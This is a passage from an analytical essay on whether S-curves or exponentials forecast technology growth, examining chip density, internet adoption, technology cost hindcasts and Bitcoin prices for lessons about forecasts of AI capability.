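Burg and Ausubel also report that the count rose as the 4.4th power of the area, and they treat this as evidence that the two are coupled. This evidence is weak because any two exponentially growing quantities are related by a power law, whether or not one affects the other. But the accounting alone is enough to establish their point that a rising count does not show that transistors are getting smaller.

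Transistor count and transistor density can rank chips in opposite orders. The Wafer-Scale Engine from the startup Cerebras, which Burg and Ausubel mention, has 1.2 trillion transistors, 15 times as many as Nvidia's H100. But it has 56 times the area of the largest GPU of its day, so a piece the size of that GPU holds only about 21 billion transistors. The H100, which is about as large as that GPU, has 80 billion.

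Chipmakers can also raise the transistor count by putting several pieces of silicon in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. Intel's *Press Kit* on Moore's law credits advanced packaging and new materials with maintaining the law's pace. Packaging can keep the number of transistors per product growing at that pace, but it does not make any one piece of silicon denser.

Burg and Ausubel conclude that the choice of vertical axis matters, and that density may explain the evolution of computing as well as transistor count does. Density is the better measure of miniaturisation, and physical limits on small features would constrain it. For AI, though, a transistor added by using a larger chip or a second piece of silicon is nearly as useful as one gained by shrinking, so the count better reflects what a developer needs.

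### Two waves or six

Burg and Ausubel first fitted transistor density with two successive exponentials, their way of expressing Moore's law with its slowdown. All the values since 1999 lay well above the fitted line, and errors in neighbouring years tended to have the same sign. They then tried sums of logistic curves.

That approach goes back to earlier work on populations and technologies. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, presented a two-wave model for systems that grow in two phases, either overlapping or in sequence. Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, added a mechanism by letting the limit itself rise along an S-curve as new technologies spread. In its simplest form:

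dN/dt = r · N · (1 − N / K(t))

Here N is the size of the population, r is its growth rate when N is far below the limit, and K(t) is the limit at time t. Growth slows as N approaches K and picks up again when K rises. Meyer and Ausubel applied the model to the populations of England and Japan, letting the limit change once for each. For chips, the limit would be the density that a manufacturing technology allows. The model gives a reason to expect further waves of growth, but it cannot predict when they will occur.

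The table compares the three fits to density. RMS is the root-mean-square error.

| Curve | Free parameters | Last ceiling (transistors per mm²) | RMS | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exponentials in succession | 4, plus the break date | none | 0.071 | −26 |
| Two logistic waves | 6 | 10 million | 0.034 | −40 |
| Six logistic waves | 18 | 8.9 million | 0.008 | −46 |

In the two-wave fit, the midpoints fall in 1979 and 2008, and each wave takes 9.5 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Burg and Ausubel give the ceilings as powers of ten. Two of the printed values are evidently wrong, because they lie far outside their own confidence intervals. The first of the two waves has a printed value of 3.0 but an interval of 3.45 to 3.50, and the last of the six waves has a printed value of 9.95 but an interval of 6.9 to 7.0. The correct values are probably about 3.5 and 6.95.

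The model applies logistic curves to density itself, but the fitting compares logarithms, so an error of one unit in the logarithm of a ceiling means the ceiling is off by a factor of ten. On a log scale, the first of the two waves appears half as high as the second (3.5 against 7.0), although its ceiling of about 3,200 transistors per mm² is only 0.03% of the second's 10 million.

The six-wave fit breaks the same record into shorter steps:

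| Wave | Midpoint | Years from 10% to 90% | Ceiling (transistors per mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1966 | 6.1 | 18 |
| B | 1972 | 5.5 | 350 |
| C | 1980 | 7.5 | 2,800 |
| D | 1991 | 5.3 | 31,000 |
| E | 1999 | 4.9 | 680,000 |
| F | 2008 | 9.5 | 8.9 million |

Each ceiling is between 8 and 22 times the one before. Burg and Ausubel find at least three years of negligible growth after each rise, which they attribute to companies continuing to sell products based on a technology to recover the cost of developing it. They also link the waves to inventions, from the planar transistor of 1959 to deep-ultraviolet lithography, but the dates match only loosely. For example, they place Intel's 80486 processor of 1989 in wave E, but by their own parameters 1989 falls in wave D, and most of wave E's growth came between about 1997 and 2001.

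By the usual conversion, the 14-point gap in AICc makes two waves about 1,100 times as well supported as two exponentials, and the next 6 points make six waves about 20 times as well supported as two waves. Both numbers probably overstate the support. With one chip a year, there are at most 55 data points, about three for each parameter of the six-wave fit. AICc also penalises the parameters but not the search that came before the fit. Burg and Ausubel used a pattern-recognition program to look for steep rises followed by flat stretches, with a preference for the flat stretches. The program found the waves in the same data later used to score the fit, which makes overfitting more likely, although Burg and Ausubel argue that taking initial estimates from the data in this way limits it.

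The printed scores are also hard to reconcile with each other. With 55 data points and the usual formula, the reported RMS errors would separate the scores of the three fits by about 77 and 118, rather than 14 and 6. The ranking would be the same, but its strength is uncertain.

More fundamentally, the study did not try a more flexible exponential. Errors that keep the same sign for years count against a fixed exponential trend with independent yearly errors, but not against exponential growth itself. If a good or bad year shifts the level of density permanently, the series will drift above and below any fixed trend while its average growth rate stays constant. Burg and Ausubel also cite repeated accelerations and decelerations, which they could pick out only after smoothing the data, but a noisy exponential has these too.

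Taken together, the six waves are still close to exponential, with ceilings that double every 27 months on average from wave A to wave F. The steps may also be partly due to the company rather than the technology. A single maker's highest density jumps when it adopts a new manufacturing process, then stays flat for a while. If several makers jump in different years, the highest density in the industry rises more smoothly.

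### Chip density after 2013

Intel stopped publishing transistor counts and chip areas in 2014, so the series ends that year, with the two-wave curve at 91% of its last ceiling. The bootstrap confidence interval for that ceiling is narrow, from about 9.1 to 10.7 million transistors per mm².

Leading chips have since far exceeded this ceiling. The Cerebras chip comes from a single wafer, and standard wafers are 300 mm across. Even if the chip covered the whole wafer, its 1.2 trillion transistors would have a density of 17 million per mm². The H100 fits inside a single lithography exposure field, which measures at most about 26 by 33 mm, so its 80 billion transistors have a density of at least 93 million per mm², more than nine times the ceiling.

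The exponential would have been closer. A doubling every 33 months from the two-wave curve's 2013 level of about 9.1 million gives about 88 million in 2022. This comparison is rough because the H100 is a GPU from another company, while the Intel series consists of general-purpose processors after its early years, and the two kinds of chip can differ in density at the same date. Extending the fitted exponential itself would also give less than 88 million, because the later data lay above the fitted line. Still, Burg and Ausubel chose each year's densest chip to represent what the industry could do, and the difference between chip types would have to be very large to explain a factor of nine.

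The forecast's failure is informative because its data ran well past the midpoint of the last wave, unlike the data behind the AI forecast of Jin and colleagues. A visible levelling-off can establish the ceiling of one wave, but the series can still rise above that ceiling if another wave follows.

Burg and Ausubel did not expect growth to end with wave F, and wrote in 2021 that the next wave was due. They also fitted a logistic curve through the inflection points of the six waves, which they call a speculative leap. The fit suggested that density would saturate after one or possibly two more waves. If each new wave brings the usual tenfold rise, the ceiling would be between about 100 million and 1 billion transistors per mm². The H100 would then be near the top of a seventh wave.

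That saves the wave model, but the model then predicts little about timing. The midpoints of the six waves are 8.4 years apart on average, which would put the seventh in about 2016, five years before Burg and Ausubel wrote that it was due. They had only unofficial estimates for Intel's newer chips, which seemed to them to show no change in trend. The pause they saw may have been limited to Intel.

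There is some sign that density growth has slowed more recently. Each of Blackwell's two pieces of silicon has 30% more transistors than the H100 and is about as large. Two years of growth at a 33-month doubling time would have added 66%. But this compares only two products, and Burg and Ausubel's record contains many such pauses.

They name demand from AI as a strong candidate for making the next wave worth its cost. If they are right, the chip and AI series are not independent, because spending on AI pays for better chips. A forecaster who uses recent chip growth to support a forecast of AI growth would then be relying partly on evidence that AI growth produced.

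### One record, four forecasts

The chip record can support very different expectations, depending on the unit, the scale of the axis and the curve:

| Reading | Measure and scale | What it suggests comes next |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | Transistors per chip, logarithmic axis | A doubling every two years, as before |
| Slowdown | Density, logarithmic axis, two straight lines | Continued doubling at a slower pace |
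| Saturation | Density to 2013, raw values | A plateau near 10 million per mm² |
| Repeated waves | Density, logarithmic axis, six S-curves | A pause, then another tenfold rise |

Plotted on raw values, the two-wave fit looks like a single S-curve centred on 2008. Adding the H100 to the same chart would shrink that S-curve to a small bump.

Our World in Data connects the exponential growth of computing to increasingly powerful AI systems. Muir and colleagues argue that each technology follows an S-curve of development, expansion and maturity, and that several of these curves add up to a long exponential trend. In their example, hard drive storage density doubled almost every year for two and a half decades through a succession of five storage technologies. On this view, a forecaster has to decide whether the AI data represent a single technology's S-curve or the long-run exponential trend.

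Chipmakers disagree about whether the law still holds. According to a later version of the article *Moore's law*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered it dead in September 2022, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, held the opposite view. Their disagreement can't be settled until both specify what they are measuring, because transistors per product can keep to the old pace while density falls behind.

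The history of chip density is most relevant to AI forecasts that extend the latest visible wave and assume that no other will follow, as Jin and colleagues do. A forecast that extended any one of the first five chip density waves in this way would have been too low by a factor of 8 to 22 by the end of the next wave.

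## Forecasts of internet adoption and what happened

Internet use should be easy to forecast with an S-curve because the share of people online cannot pass 100%, whereas the maximum number of transistors per square millimetre isn't known in advance. Some forecasters still placed the end of rapid growth in internet use in the early 2000s, when only about one person in six was online.

### Why the number of users follows an S-curve

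Samaddar, Nargundkar and Chatterjee (2002), in *E-Market Infrastructure Planning and Internet Growth*, name two assumptions behind the curve. Existing users speed up adoption, because people hear about a technology from those who have it and because a network is worth more when more people are on it. Adoption then slows as fewer potential users are left to join.

Frank Bass's model of 1969, a standard tool in marketing research, combines these assumptions in one equation:

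dN/dt = (p + q · N/K) · (K − N)

N is the number of people who have adopted the technology and K the number who ever will, so K − N people have yet to adopt it. Each of them has a yearly rate p of adopting independently of existing users, for example after seeing an advertisement. The term q · N/K is the additional rate due to the influence of existing users. With K = 100, p = 0.01 and q = 0.4, there is 1 new user a year at the start, 10.5 when 50 people have adopted and 3.7 when 90 have. If p is zero, the equation gives the logistic curve.

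Some evidence suggests that internet users attract more users. Andrés, Cuberes and colleagues (2010), in *The diffusion of the Internet*, studied 214 countries from 1990 to 2004. They found that 10% more users in one year was associated with 5% to 7% more the next, after controlling for income, phone lines, computers and the price of calls. They attribute this to network effects, but anything else that makes growth persist, such as steady investment in cables, could produce a similar result.

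### Why the argument does not cover capability

AI products may well spread in this way, but Bass's equation has no term for what a technology can do. An AI system that helps build its successor would also create feedback, but of a different kind, and a forecaster would have to measure its strength. Capability also has no known ceiling that could take the place of K.

The shape of the internet's growth curve depends heavily on what is counted. Our World in Data's *Share of individuals using the internet* (2026) counts anyone who has been online in the last three months, so a person who checks email once counts as much as one who streams films all day. Use has grown much faster than the number of users. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, reports in *Measuring digital development* (2025) that the number of users grew by 3.3% in 2025, while traffic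 on fixed broadband grew by about 18%, from 6.2 to 7.3 trillion gigabytes.

This is also true of other technologies. Andrés and colleagues cite research by Comín, Hobijn and Rovito on technologies of the last 200 years, which found that a country's level of technology typically departs from an S-curve once the measure includes how much the technology is used. AI capability is also a level rather than a number of users, so an S-curve in internet users is little reason to expect one in AI capability.

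### The forecast that the boom was over

*The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) applied a model of natural growth under competition to internet use worldwide. Modis concluded that the boom years were over and that growth in use was slowing everywhere, although 68% of people in the United States were online, 45% in Europe and only 8% in the rest of the world. He expected slow new phases of growth in poorer countries, and thought significant growth outside the United States and Europe was a couple of decades away.

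The table gives the percentage of people online by region. The figures up to 2023 are ITU data from the article *Global Internet usage*. The 2025 figures come from ITU's 2025 report, which gives a single range for the three leading regions.

| Region | 2005 | 2010 | 2017 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 46 | 67 | 80 | 91 | 88–93 |
| Americas | 36 | 49 | 66 | 87 | 88–93 |
| Commonwealth of Independent States | 10 | 34 | 68 | 89 | 88–93 |
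| Asia-Pacific | 9 | 23 | 44 | 66 | 77 |
| Arab States | 8 | 26 | 44 | 69 | 70 |
| Africa | 2 | 10 | 22 | 37 | 36 |
| World | 16 | 30 | 48 | 67 | 74 |

ITU revises earlier years in each edition, so Africa's apparent dip after 2023 is probably not real. Revisions can be large: the 2025 edition put internet use in low-income countries at 23%, and ITU (2026) put it at 32%, far too big an increase for one year of growth.

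The forecast for the world as a whole is wrong under any plausible revision. ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026), citing ITU statistics, puts the number of users at just over a billion in 2005. ITU estimates 6.3 billion for 2026, or 76% of the world's population. In developing countries, which are roughly Modis's "rest of the world", the share rose from 8% in 2005 to 21% in 2010 and 41% in 2017. The growth that Modis expected to begin around 2025 was largely complete in Asia by then.

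He was right about the United States. Use there rose from 22% in 1997 to 63% in 2004, a gain of 41 percentage points. In the seven years after his figure of 68%, it rose only 13 points, to 81% in 2012, according to the technology-analysis site Asymco. His pessimism was also more accurate for Africa, where barely more than a third of people were online after two decades. But in Europe, where he already saw a slowdown at 45%, the share later doubled.

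Mobile phones probably explain much of the error. In Andrés and colleagues' data, which end in 2004, having 10% more phone lines per person was associated with having 21% more internet users, and 10% more computers with 23% more. A country with few of either had poor prospects for internet adoption. Today low-income countries have only 0.6 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, so most of their internet users must go online by mobile phone. A ceiling based on computers and phone lines might have been about right for 2005 but useless for 2025, because a new technology had raised the limit, in Meyer and Ausubel's terms.

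### A ceiling for internet hosts

In 2002, a few years before Modis, Samaddar and colleagues looked for a ceiling in the number of internet hosts, which are machines with their own internet address. In 1998, Samaddar and two other researchers had found that an exponential fitted the counts up to January 1994 better than S-curves did. The 2002 study had 78 quarterly counts, from 1981 to early 2001. It fitted three curves to the first 70 and kept the last eight for a hindcast. One of the three was the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling, compared with 50% for a logistic curve.

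| Curve | R² | Ceiling (hosts) | Fastest growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.9981 | 101 million | mid-1999 |
| Gompertz | 0.9977 | 2.6 billion | early 2012 |
| Exponential | 0.8889 | none | none |

The logistic and Gompertz curves differ by only 0.0004 in R², but their ceilings differ by a factor of 26. Although the logistic curve had the higher R², its ceiling was below the 110 million hosts that the internet already had in January 2001. Samaddar and colleagues therefore preferred the Gompertz curve, which came closest to the held-out counts, and concluded that a finite limit "appears now to be in sight".

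The hindcast was a good way to choose between the two S-curves, but it was unfair to the exponential. The formula they used for it was

Y = A + e^(BT)

where T is the number of quarters. It has no factor in front of the exponential term to set the starting level, so B has to fit both the level and the growth. The fitted curve ends up nearly tripling every year, while the actual count was growing by about 60% a year. A forecaster who simply assumed that hosts would keep multiplying as they had over the previous two years would have predicted 116 million for early 2001, about 6% too many. The published Gompertz parameters give about 99 million, which is 10% too few. So the held-out counts are no evidence that exponential growth had stopped.

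### How little early data reveal about a ceiling

A simple example of the difficulty is two hypothetical countries that each start with 0.5% of people online. In both, internet use follows a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 0.4 a year. The only difference is that use will level off at 20% of people in one country and 75% in the other.

| Years from start | Ceiling 20% | Ceiling 75% |
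|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 11.7% | 20.1% |
| 15 | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| 20 | 19.7% | 71.4% |

After five years, an error of 10% in a survey would be enough to confuse the two countries.

The information about the ceiling lies in how far growth has slowed. For a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, the ceiling is

K = L / (1 − g/r)

where L is the present level, g the present growth rate and r the initial one. Suppose that L is 3.3% and r is known to be 0.4. A present growth rate of 0.33 then implies a ceiling of 19%, 0.36 implies 33%, and 0.38 implies 66%. At 0.39 the ceiling comes out at 132%, which is impossible for a share of the population, and at 0.40 there is no ceiling at all. One bad year could move the estimate from one end of this range to the other. In practice r is uncertain too.

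The formula suggests that an estimated ceiling could be too high or too low. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on forecasting the energy transition, Wagenvoort (2026) finds that standard fitting methods tend to underestimate it. The bias can persist even when the data cover 30% of the curve, and individual estimates vary widely around their average.

The same fits estimate the growth rate and the size of the noise with little bias, so Wagenvoort uses those two estimates to simulate many series with known ceilings. He fits an S-curve to each, measures how far the fitted ceiling typically falls below the true one, and raises the estimate from the real data accordingly. For electric vehicles and solar power, the corrected ceilings suggest sustained further growth.

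This procedure, a form of parametric bootstrap, can correct the average error but not the scatter. It also assumes that the simulated series grow in the same way as the real one. If the real series is about to start another wave, as chip density did several times, simulations of a single wave won't predict it.

### Countries that adopt at different times

World internet use was the sum of many national adoption curves, and a single S-curve fits such a sum badly. Suppose the world consists of five countries of equal size. In each, internet use rises along the same logistic curve to 80%, with a growth rate of 0.5 a year, but one country reaches its midpoint in 2000 and the other four in 2020. By 2008 the first country is at 79% and the others are each at 0.2%, so the world total is 16% and hardly rising. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 16% would fit the data up to then almost perfectly,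 even though world use will eventually approach 80%.

Andrés and colleagues fitted logistic curves to internet adoption data for 1990 to 2004, first for the whole world and then for two income groups. One of these groups combined high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

| Group | Estimated ceiling | Standard error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.2% | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Richer countries | 41.0% | 1.6 | 0.99 |
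| Poorer countries | 7.3% | 0.3 | 0.99 |

World internet use was about 16% in 2005, the year after the data ended, and is now nearly five times the estimated ceiling. The fitted world curve grows fastest around 2001, at just under 2 percentage points a year, but actual use grew by an average of 2.8 points a year between 2005 and 2010. Andrés and colleagues advise against judging the fit by its R².

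The fitted curve was already well past its midpoint in 2004, so early data alone do not explain this failure, and a correction like Wagenvoort's would probably have changed the estimate little. The problem was that countries were at very different stages of adoption. In 2004, 63% of Americans and 39% of people in France were online, compared with 12% in Brazil, 7.2% in China and 0.9% in Tanzania. Andrés and colleagues also found 62 countries that never reached 1% in their data. The slowdown in rich countries dominated the total because growth in China and elsewhere was still too small to offset it.

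Splitting the world into two groups did not solve the problem, since each group still combined countries at different stages. Internet use still varies widely between countries, from 8.6% in Burundi to 100% in Bahrain, according to World Bank data republished in World Report Now's *Internet users by country*.

Similarly, an average measure of AI capability could combine skills at different stages of progress. The average may flatten because systems have nearly mastered some skills while others have barely begun to improve. A forecaster who sees it level off would need to look at the separate skills before concluding that capability has reached a limit.

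### What the S-curve got right

The S-curve described internet adoption well in rich countries. *Are We Losing Momentum?*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that high-income countries had about five years of slow growth, twelve years of rapid growth from 1995 to 2007, and slow growth since 2008, by which time more than 65% of people were online. The column treated 85% as universal access, partly because use in these countries seemed to have levelled off between 80% and 90%. Use has since reached 93%, so even this plateau was somewhat higher than it looked.

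Adoption curves also look similar across countries. Asymco plotted the ratio of users to non-users on a logarithmic scale, on which a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% becomes a straight line. Nearly all the countries it examined had close to straight lines and differed mainly in timing. A late start in poorer countries was therefore weak evidence that adoption there would level off at a low ceiling, and a forecaster in 2005 could have used the American curve as a guide to what might happen elsewhere.

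In 2014 Asymco extrapolated the trend in worldwide internet adoption, which put the midpoint in 2016 and saturation between 2030 and 2035, a little earlier than the date of near-saturation that Jin and colleagues infer from their internet fit. The world passed 50% in 2019. Asymco's values for 2012 and 2013 imply somewhat more than 80% online in 2025, compared with ITU's figure of 74%. That is a respectable result after twelve years, and far closer than the 16% ceiling. The forecasts differ because Asymco took its ceiling from the size of the population and used the data only to estimate the timing.

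Andrés and colleagues made a similar calculation for poorer countries. They replaced the fitted ceiling of 7.3% with the 41% estimated for richer countries, and the curve then reached 40% in 2017. ITU's figure for developing countries that year was 41%. The close match is partly luck, because the two groups of countries are not identical and the borrowed ceiling was much too low, since use in developing countries had reached 60% by 2023. But it does show that the early data contained useful information about the speed of adoption, even though they gave a very poor estimate of its final level.

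Forecasters could make short-range predictions without assuming a ceiling on adoption. The column in Communications of the ACM applied standard time-series methods, which extend recent trends, to data up to 2017 and 2018. It projected that 70% of the world and 31% of people in the least developed countries would be online by 2025. ITU's figures were 74% and 34%. The column was less accurate about plateaus, warning that growth in low-income countries might slow once about 13% of people were online, a level those countries have since far exceeded.

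Predicted dates for complete saturation were less stable. The blogger cc (2018), in *Social Media Users*, fitted a quadratic curve to ITU's figures up to 2017, and it reached 100% around 2030. Adding a market-research firm's forecasts for the next few years moved the date to 2040. A fifth-degree polynomial fitted the extended series with a higher R² and moved the date back to about 2030. None of these curves is capped at 100%, so the dates show only where each curve passes that level. They don't indicate when, or whether, the last non-users will come online.

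## Growth models tested on dozens of technologies

A forecast for a single technology, such as chips or the internet, can succeed or fail by luck. A stricter approach is to use one rule to "forecast" the past of many technologies from their earlier data, which gives a typical error that a forecaster can attach to a new prediction. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer.

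### A random walk with a trend

Farmer and Lafond generalise Moore's law to mean that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage a year, apart from random shocks:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the average yearly change in y_t, which is negative if the technology is improving. The shock n_t has a standard deviation of K. Statisticians call this model a geometric random walk with drift.

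The more common approach fits a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treats each year's deviation as temporary. In a random walk, shocks persist, so if a factory fire raises the cost this year, next year's fall starts from the higher level. The random walk is the more flexible kind of exponential that Burg and Ausubel did not fit to chip density. On average it forecast costs better than the straight line, especially a few years ahead.

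Farmer and Lafond forecast by taking the average yearly change over the last m years and continuing at that rate from the latest value. The intermediate years cancel out, so the forecast depends only on the first and last values in the window. If a cost has fallen from 100 to 60 in five years, the forecast for five years later is 36. If the latest value had been 66, the forecast would have been 43.6. A 10% higher latest value makes the forecast 21% higher because it changes both the starting point and the estimated rate.

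### More than 8,000 hindcasts

In the main tests, m was 5, so each forecast used six years of data. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond started at the sixth year and forecast every later year in the record. They then moved forward a year, estimated the rate again, and repeated this to the end of the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

Long series contribute far more forecasts than short ones. A series of T years yields (T − 6)(T − 5)/2 forecasts, which is 45 for a 15-year record and 2,701 for the 79-year record of American milk. Milk alone accounts for a third of all forecasts and a fifth of those within the 20-year limit. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving each technology equal weight did not qualitatively change the results. The pattern of error growth also held when they removed half the technologies at random.

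### How the error grows with the horizon

If costs follow the random walk, the expected squared error is

E[(ℰ/K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

ℰ is the forecast error in the logarithm of cost, K̂ is the estimated size of the yearly shocks, and τ is the number of years ahead. The term τ comes from the shocks that will occur over those years. The term τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated rate, which the forecast repeats every year, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The factor in front allows for estimating K from only a few yearly changes. It is 2 when m = 5 and approaches 1 in long records.

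With m = 5, the sum τ + τ²/5 is 1.2 one year ahead and 10 five years ahead, so the expected squared error is about eight times larger at five years, and the typical error, its square root, is nearly three times larger. Beyond five years, most of the expected squared error comes from error in the estimated rate.

The errors that Farmer and Lafond found were larger than this. The simple formula gave squared errors that were too small by about a factor of two. They attribute the gap to autocorrelation, meaning that part of one year's shock carries over into the next:

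n_t = v_t + θ · v_(t−1)

The v terms are independent shocks and θ is the share carried over. In the error formula, (τ + τ²/m) then becomes A*/(1 + θ²), where

A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) · (τ + τ²/m)

A value of θ = 0.63 matches the observed errors well. The table compares the two versions for m = 5 and leaves out the factor of 2 that applies to both.

| Years ahead | Error in the rate, τ²/5 | Total without autocorrelation | Total with θ = 0.63 |
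|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 51 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 171 |

With autocorrelation, the squared error grows about 14-fold between one and five years ahead. The second formula is only approximate for such a short window, so Farmer and Lafond used simulations to test it.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it reproduces the size of the observed errors. Averaging the estimates of θ from the individual series gives only about 0.25, which is too low to account for those errors. The difference may arise because short series give poor estimates of θ. But the higher value could also reflect something the model leaves out, such as real changes in a technology's rate of improvement. Farmer and Lafond say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified.

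### One error distribution for all technologies

The fitted trends imply that costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 10% for solar panels and 2% for milk. Dividing each error by the technology's own K̂ and by the square root of the growth term puts the errors for all the technologies on one scale. If the model is right, the rescaled errors for milk and memory chips should follow the same Student's t distribution, with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, because K̂ is uncertain.

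Farmer and Lafond tested this on 10,000 simulated copies of their data and forecasts. With θ = 0.63, between 16% and 21% of the copies deviated more from the predicted distribution than the real errors did, depending on how they measured the deviation. The real errors were therefore consistent with the model. With θ = 0.25, only about 1% of the copies or less deviated more than the real errors.

A forecaster can therefore estimate a new technology's rate of change and volatility from its own record, and use the other technologies to estimate how forecast errors grow. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when the price was 82 cents per watt. Their median forecast for 2030 was about 15 cents, with a 95% range from 2 cents to $1.18. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower than in 2013, compared with about 1% if the model had no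 autocorrelation.

Forecasts based on longer windows of past data had smaller errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window the main test allowed. For these technologies, using the whole record was better than relying on the latest few years. But there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although few series were long enough to test this.

### Progress by the calendar or by production

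Moore's law relates cost to time. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft by Theodore Wright, relates it to experience. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage:

y = y₀ + ω · x

Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production and ω is the experience exponent. For solar panels ω is about −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by about 23%.

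Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six such laws using hindcasts on 62 technologies and ranked Wright's law first. Farmer and Lafond describe the result as roughly a tie between Wright's law and Moore's law. They also object that the paper's statistical model treated deviations from the trend as temporary, which made short-term forecasts less accurate on average.

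*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison of Wright's law and Moore's law on 51 technologies, using models in which shocks have lasting effects. The Wright's law forecasts used the true future production, which gave them a large advantage because a real forecaster would not know it. They were still only slightly more accurate than the Moore's law forecasts, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

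This happened because cumulative production usually grows at a steady rate. If its logarithm rises by r a year, Wright's law predicts that log cost will change by ωr a year, which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar panels, ω is −0.380 and r is 0.318, so the predicted change is −0.121, the same as the measured trend. Cumulative production can grow steadily even when yearly output is erratic, because summing smooths out the fluctuations. For titanium sponge, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.52 for annual production and 0.20 for cumulative production.

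The two laws give different predictions when production speeds up or stops. If Wright's law describes a cause, building more would bring costs down sooner, while under Moore's law costs would fall on schedule regardless of production. Lafond and colleagues note that causation can also run the other way, since a lower price raises demand and therefore production. Similarly, if the resources that go into AI grow at a constant rate, a trend fitted to time can look as good as one fitted to those resources, but the two would give different forecasts for a year in which investment fell.

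### When the best fit gives the worse forecast

*Bitcoin's Power Law* (Baquero and Menezes, 2026) compared growth curves on daily Bitcoin prices from 2010 to 2026. A sum of three S-curves in the logarithm of price, with ten parameters, fit best in-sample. The main alternative was a power law, in which price rises as a fixed power of the time since Bitcoin began in January 2009. The power law has two parameters and no ceiling, although its percentage growth slows over time. The three S-curves had an AIC 2,547 points lower, which is a very large margin by the usual standards for AIC differences.

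For each year from 2014 to 2024, Baquero and Menezes then fitted each model to the data from before 1 January and forecast up to two years ahead. The table shows their average errors converted to factors, so 2 means a forecast was typically twice or half the actual price.

| Forecast | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest price, unchanged | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
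| Power law | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Three S-curves | 1.9 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Random walk with drift | 1.3 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 14.5 |

When forecasting two years ahead, the model with the best in-sample fit did worse than repeating the latest price, though the difference was not statistically significant. The three fitted waves have midpoints in 2011, 2013 and 2018. With no fourth wave, the forecasts flatten out and miss any new rise.

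Baquero and Menezes also generated artificial prices from a power law with strongly autocorrelated noise. Three S-curves fit these data better than the power law too, by 4,552 AIC points, even though the data contained no waves. Persistent noise looks like a series of slow rises and pauses, which a flexible curve follows. A large AIC lead on data with persistent noise, such as the running totals that Jin and colleagues fitted, is therefore poor evidence that the waves are real or that the last one is about to end.

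The Bitcoin result rests on only 11 forecasts at each horizon, and the power law's lead over the three S-curves at two years was barely significant (p = 0.049). Hindsight also influenced the choice of models. People proposed the power law over the past decade, after seeing part of the record it had to forecast, and Baquero and Menezes chose three waves after looking at the number of cycles in Bitcoin's history.

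The random walk with drift, the type of model that worked for technology costs, did very badly at forecasting Bitcoin's price two years ahead. It assumes a constant average growth rate, but under the fitted power law, growth in log price slows from about 1.1 a year in early 2014 to about 0.4 in early 2024, so a rate averaged over the past would usually be too high. This failure does not undermine Farmer and Lafond's results, because Bitcoin's price is a market price rather than a production cost, but it shows that a rule can fail on a new kind of series.

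A smaller experiment produced a similar reversal. In *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, Rovai (2026) ran simple programs that generate candidate equations, check them on random inputs and add those that pass to a growing collection of rules. Five long runs lasted 500 steps each. Rovai compared a power law with a saturating curve:

N(t) = a · t^k / (1 + μ · t^k)

N is the number of rules after t steps. The curve levels off at a/μ, where μ sets the strength of saturation and is unrelated to the cost trend above. The saturating curve had the best AIC in all five runs whenever the fit covered at least the first 200 steps.

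Rovai then fitted both curves to the first 100 steps and forecast the other 400. The power law was more accurate all five times, and the saturating curve's error was 1.8 to 22 times as large. The saturating curve probably did worse because the runs had barely begun to saturate, so its fitted ceiling was too low.

The count of five out of five slightly overstates the reversal, because the fits and the forecasts used different stretches of data. On the first 100 steps alone, the saturating curve had the best AIC in only three of the five runs. A forecaster who chose by AIC at that point would have picked the saturating curve in those three runs, and the power law forecast more accurately in each of them.

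Rovai also tested the curves on two libraries of computer-checked mathematics, and the saturating curve forecast one of them better than the power law did. For mathlib4, he fitted the number of new files over 30 months and forecast the next 30, and the saturating curve's error was about a seventh of the power law's. For mathcomp, an older library measured by code changes, the power law did better by a factor of about 67. Here too, the mathlib4 forecast reverses the in-sample ranking, but this time in favor of the saturating curve, which had failed almost completely when fitted to the full 60 months (R² of 0.02, against 0.97 for the power law). Rovai attributes that failure to the fitting routine getting stuck on poor parameter values.

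### How far the results apply to AI

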